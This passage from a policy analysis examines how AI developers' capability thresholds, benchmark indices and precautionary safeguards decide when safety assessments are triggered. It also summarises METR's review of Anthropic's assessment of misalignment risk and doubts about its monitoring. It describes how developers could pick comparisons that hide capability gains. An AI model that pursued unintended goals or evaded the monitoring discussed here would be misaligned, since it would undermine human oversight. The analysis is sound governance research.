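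Mythos Preview is also an unusual reference because Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. The risk of misuse depends on who can use a model as well as on what it can do. A model slightly weaker than a restricted one could bring a dangerous ability to the general public for the first time, and a trigger based only on capability would not account for this. OpenAI partly addresses this by requiring a new assessment after a significant change in deployment conditions, such as releasing a model's weights, even when the model is unchanged.

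### Changing the scale without changing the policy

A developer can move a threshold without editing its policy if it changes how capability is measured. Suppose the policy requires an assessment after a 5-point gain, and an update to the index compresses the upper part of the scale by 10 percent. A gain there that used to measure 5.4 points now measures 4.9, so the assessment is no longer due. This can happen without the developer intending it, and outsiders may not notice.

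Companies control their policies much more tightly than the scales they use to measure capabilities. Anthropic requires its board to approve any change to its policy and publishes a log of the changes. The policy requires neither step when the benchmarks behind the AECI change. In October 2024, the company also stopped specifying evaluations in advance, partly because its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve them first. This is understandable, since a board can't review every repair to a test, but it lets staff change what a threshold means in practice while the board oversees only its wording.

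Recalculating older models' scores, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.8, keeps comparisons between models fair, but it does not update a number written into a policy. A developer could treat a change to the scale as a change to the policy if it reverses a past decision. Staff would apply the old and new scales to the last few models, and the board would have to approve the update only if the two scales gave different answers on whether a model had met a trigger.

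### How a developer could benefit from its choices

A developer that wants to avoid an assessment can choose among reasonable ways of comparing results, without falsifying any. In the following hypothetical example, the rule requires an assessment after an average gain of 5 points.

| Model | Coding | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last fully assessed model | 58 | 44 | 40 |
| Latest release | 62 | 50 | 41 |
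| New model | 65 | 60 | 42 |

| Comparison | Average gain | Assessment required? |
|---|---|---|
| With the latest release, equal weights | 4.7 | No |
| With the latest release, half the weight on hacking | 6.0 | Yes |
| With the latest release, without the hacking test | 2.0 | No |
| With the last fully assessed model, equal weights | 8.3 | Yes |

The developer could plausibly justify dropping the hacking test after finding faulty tasks in it, or giving every field equal weight for simplicity. In this case, either choice would hide the largest gain. A rule that applies when any one field gains 5 points would catch the 10-point rise in hacking without weights, although testing more fields would also produce more false alarms.

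A company launching a product also has an incentive to show customers a large improvement, so it may present the new model as a major advance while its safety staff describe the change as modest. Both descriptions could be honest if they rest on different tests. A reviewer should ask the company to reconcile them, starting with the tests that appear in the announcement but not in the safety analysis.

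Choosing the tests, their weights and the reference model before the results arrive removes most of a developer's freedom to influence when a commitment takes effect. Tests can break, so the developer also has to decide in advance who can grant exceptions. An outside evaluator is better placed than the product team to judge whether a test has become unreliable or merely inconvenient.

### Numerical triggers and expert judgement

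With a numerical trigger, a company commits itself before it knows how burdensome compliance will be. Outsiders can check whether the number has been reached, and staff who want an assessment don't have to persuade colleagues who want to release the model. The proposal to require safeguards once a model can complete the TLO attack has the same advantages.

The case for judgement is that a fixed number can be wrong in either direction. Anthropic gave this reason in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance. Such tests may miss new risks, or they may be much easier than the real danger and trigger safeguards too early. At the same time, Anthropic dropped its requirements that testers use 1 percent of training compute on elicitation and that there be a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the danger level. It explained that specific methods can become outdated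 and that the science of evaluation was too immature to say how large the buffer should be. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic says it can't yet describe in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, so it requires a strong argument for safety instead.

SWE-bench Verified became unreliable within two years, and Anthropic's own AI research tasks saturated so quickly that they can no longer show that a model is below a threshold. A policy that had tied safeguards to a score on either would have needed repeated amendments.

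Critics reply that the looser policy gives up the benefit of committing in advance. It is harder to show that a company has broken a promise about models that are "significantly more capable" than a promise to run an assessment after a fourfold increase. The company also makes the judgement when it has the most to lose from delay. Uncertainty about the right buffer is a poor reason to have none, since a buffer that is too large does less harm than a missing one. Defenders of the new policy can answer that the old numbers were less binding than they looked, because Anthropic was always free to rewrite them. That is true, but a rewrite is public and needs the board's approval, whereas an unexpectedly lenient judgement can go unnoticed.

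Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. It acknowledges in its policy that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and recommends that outside bodies eventually decide which safety arguments are adequate. For now, the policy requires outside review only in limited circumstances. The requirement applies when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its automated research threshold, and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic oversight body, can also request a review. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, that mistake can therefore remove the requirement for outside review.

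A numerical threshold is useful for deciding when to start an assessment, because a false alarm then leads only to an unnecessary assessment. Judgement is better for interpreting the results, because people can consider evidence that no single test captures. OpenAI takes roughly this approach. It sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, and the Safety Advisory Group then considers all the evidence and recommends safeguards, no action or a deeper investigation. Company leaders can reject the recommendation, though, so the arrangement depends on their willingness to accept an inconvenient answer.

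### What depends on the measurement: METR's October 2026 review

How much a capability measurement matters depends on what else protects against the danger. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, assessed Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

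METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Because the conclusion relied on the capability measurement without support from strong safeguards, discovering that the tests had underestimated the models' abilities could have overturned it. Such an error would have mattered less if strong safeguards had also supported the conclusion.

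An argument from limited capability also stops holding as models improve. Suppose the best model is 10 points below the level needed to carry out serious sabotage, and capabilities rise by 27 points a year. The argument holds for about four and a half months, or about three if the measurement overstated the margin by 3 points. Both periods are shorter than the longest permitted gap between Anthropic's risk reports. METR's October review covered the models of July, and Anthropic had released stronger ones by early November. A developer that relies on this argument should therefore state how large a capability gain would invalidate it, and begin the next analysis when that gain occurs.

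### Duties tied to an index value

One way to return to firm numbers is to tie duties to a general index such as the ECI, much as Pachocki proposes to tie limits to perplexity. California's law instead defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than that. A threshold based on an index would track what models can do even when developers need less computation to build them.

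A single value would be hard to apply before release, when most duties should take effect. Epoch AI needs at least four suitable scores for a model, and outside testers usually produce theirs after release. A law would have to require developers to run the named benchmarks themselves and submit every result. Such a law would also turn Epoch AI's technical decisions into regulatory ones. For example, how Epoch AI treats perfect scores could determine whether a company had to delay a product.

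An index value is better suited to starting an assessment than to requiring a particular safeguard, because a general index may miss a specialised danger. A workable rule would require a full assessment if, in a single fit of the index, there is at least a 10 percent chance that a new model is at least 5 points above the last fully assessed one. The same test would apply to a separate index for each dangerous field. This rule accounts for error, creep and changes to the scale, but it still depends on a supply of hard benchmarks.

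### Acting when a threshold cannot be ruled out

Precautionary activation means applying safeguards before anyone has shown that a model crossed a threshold. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if staff could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, the company had to act as though the model had passed it. Anthropic expected that there might be long periods when it could not show that its models were close to the threshold, but the models were too capable for it to rule out that they had passed it. OpenAI took the same approach with ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. The company applied its safeguards for High biological capability without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

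If a developer needs safeguards only after a test proves danger, weak tests save it money. Requiring safeguards until a test shows the danger to be absent gives the developer a reason to build better tests, because weak ones then cost it money.

OpenAI's Astra model is the clearest example. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of evaluations, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI tightened security, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that finding, these measures would have started 25 days later.

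OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered, and many training and evaluation jobs were still on hold in mid-August. The company also paused RL training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run, partly in response to a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did less than a literal reading of its framework might suggest. For a Critical model, the framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote stricter controls and let work that met them continue.

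"Cannot rule out" needs a limit, because no test can reduce the chance of danger to zero. Let *p* be the probability that the model is above the threshold, *H* the harm from leaving out safeguards that it needs, and *C* the cost of safeguards that it doesn't need. Applying them is worthwhile if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*)

If the harm is nine times the cost, the developer should act once the probability exceeds 10 percent. The model in the earlier example, 3 points below an ECI threshold, exceeds that level because it has about a 16 percent chance of being above the threshold. If the safeguard is a complete halt in development, *C* is much larger and the required probability rises. Developers can therefore reasonably apply safeguards with a small *C* early and wait for stronger evidence before applying those with the largest *C*, as OpenAI in effect did with Astra.

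OpenAI has begun to move away from triggers for the largest training runs. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run, and says that a framework for this is in preparation. Such a rule would apply whether or not the new model was much better than the last. The developer would still have to measure capability to write a convincing argument, but it would have to write one even if it underestimated the model's capability.
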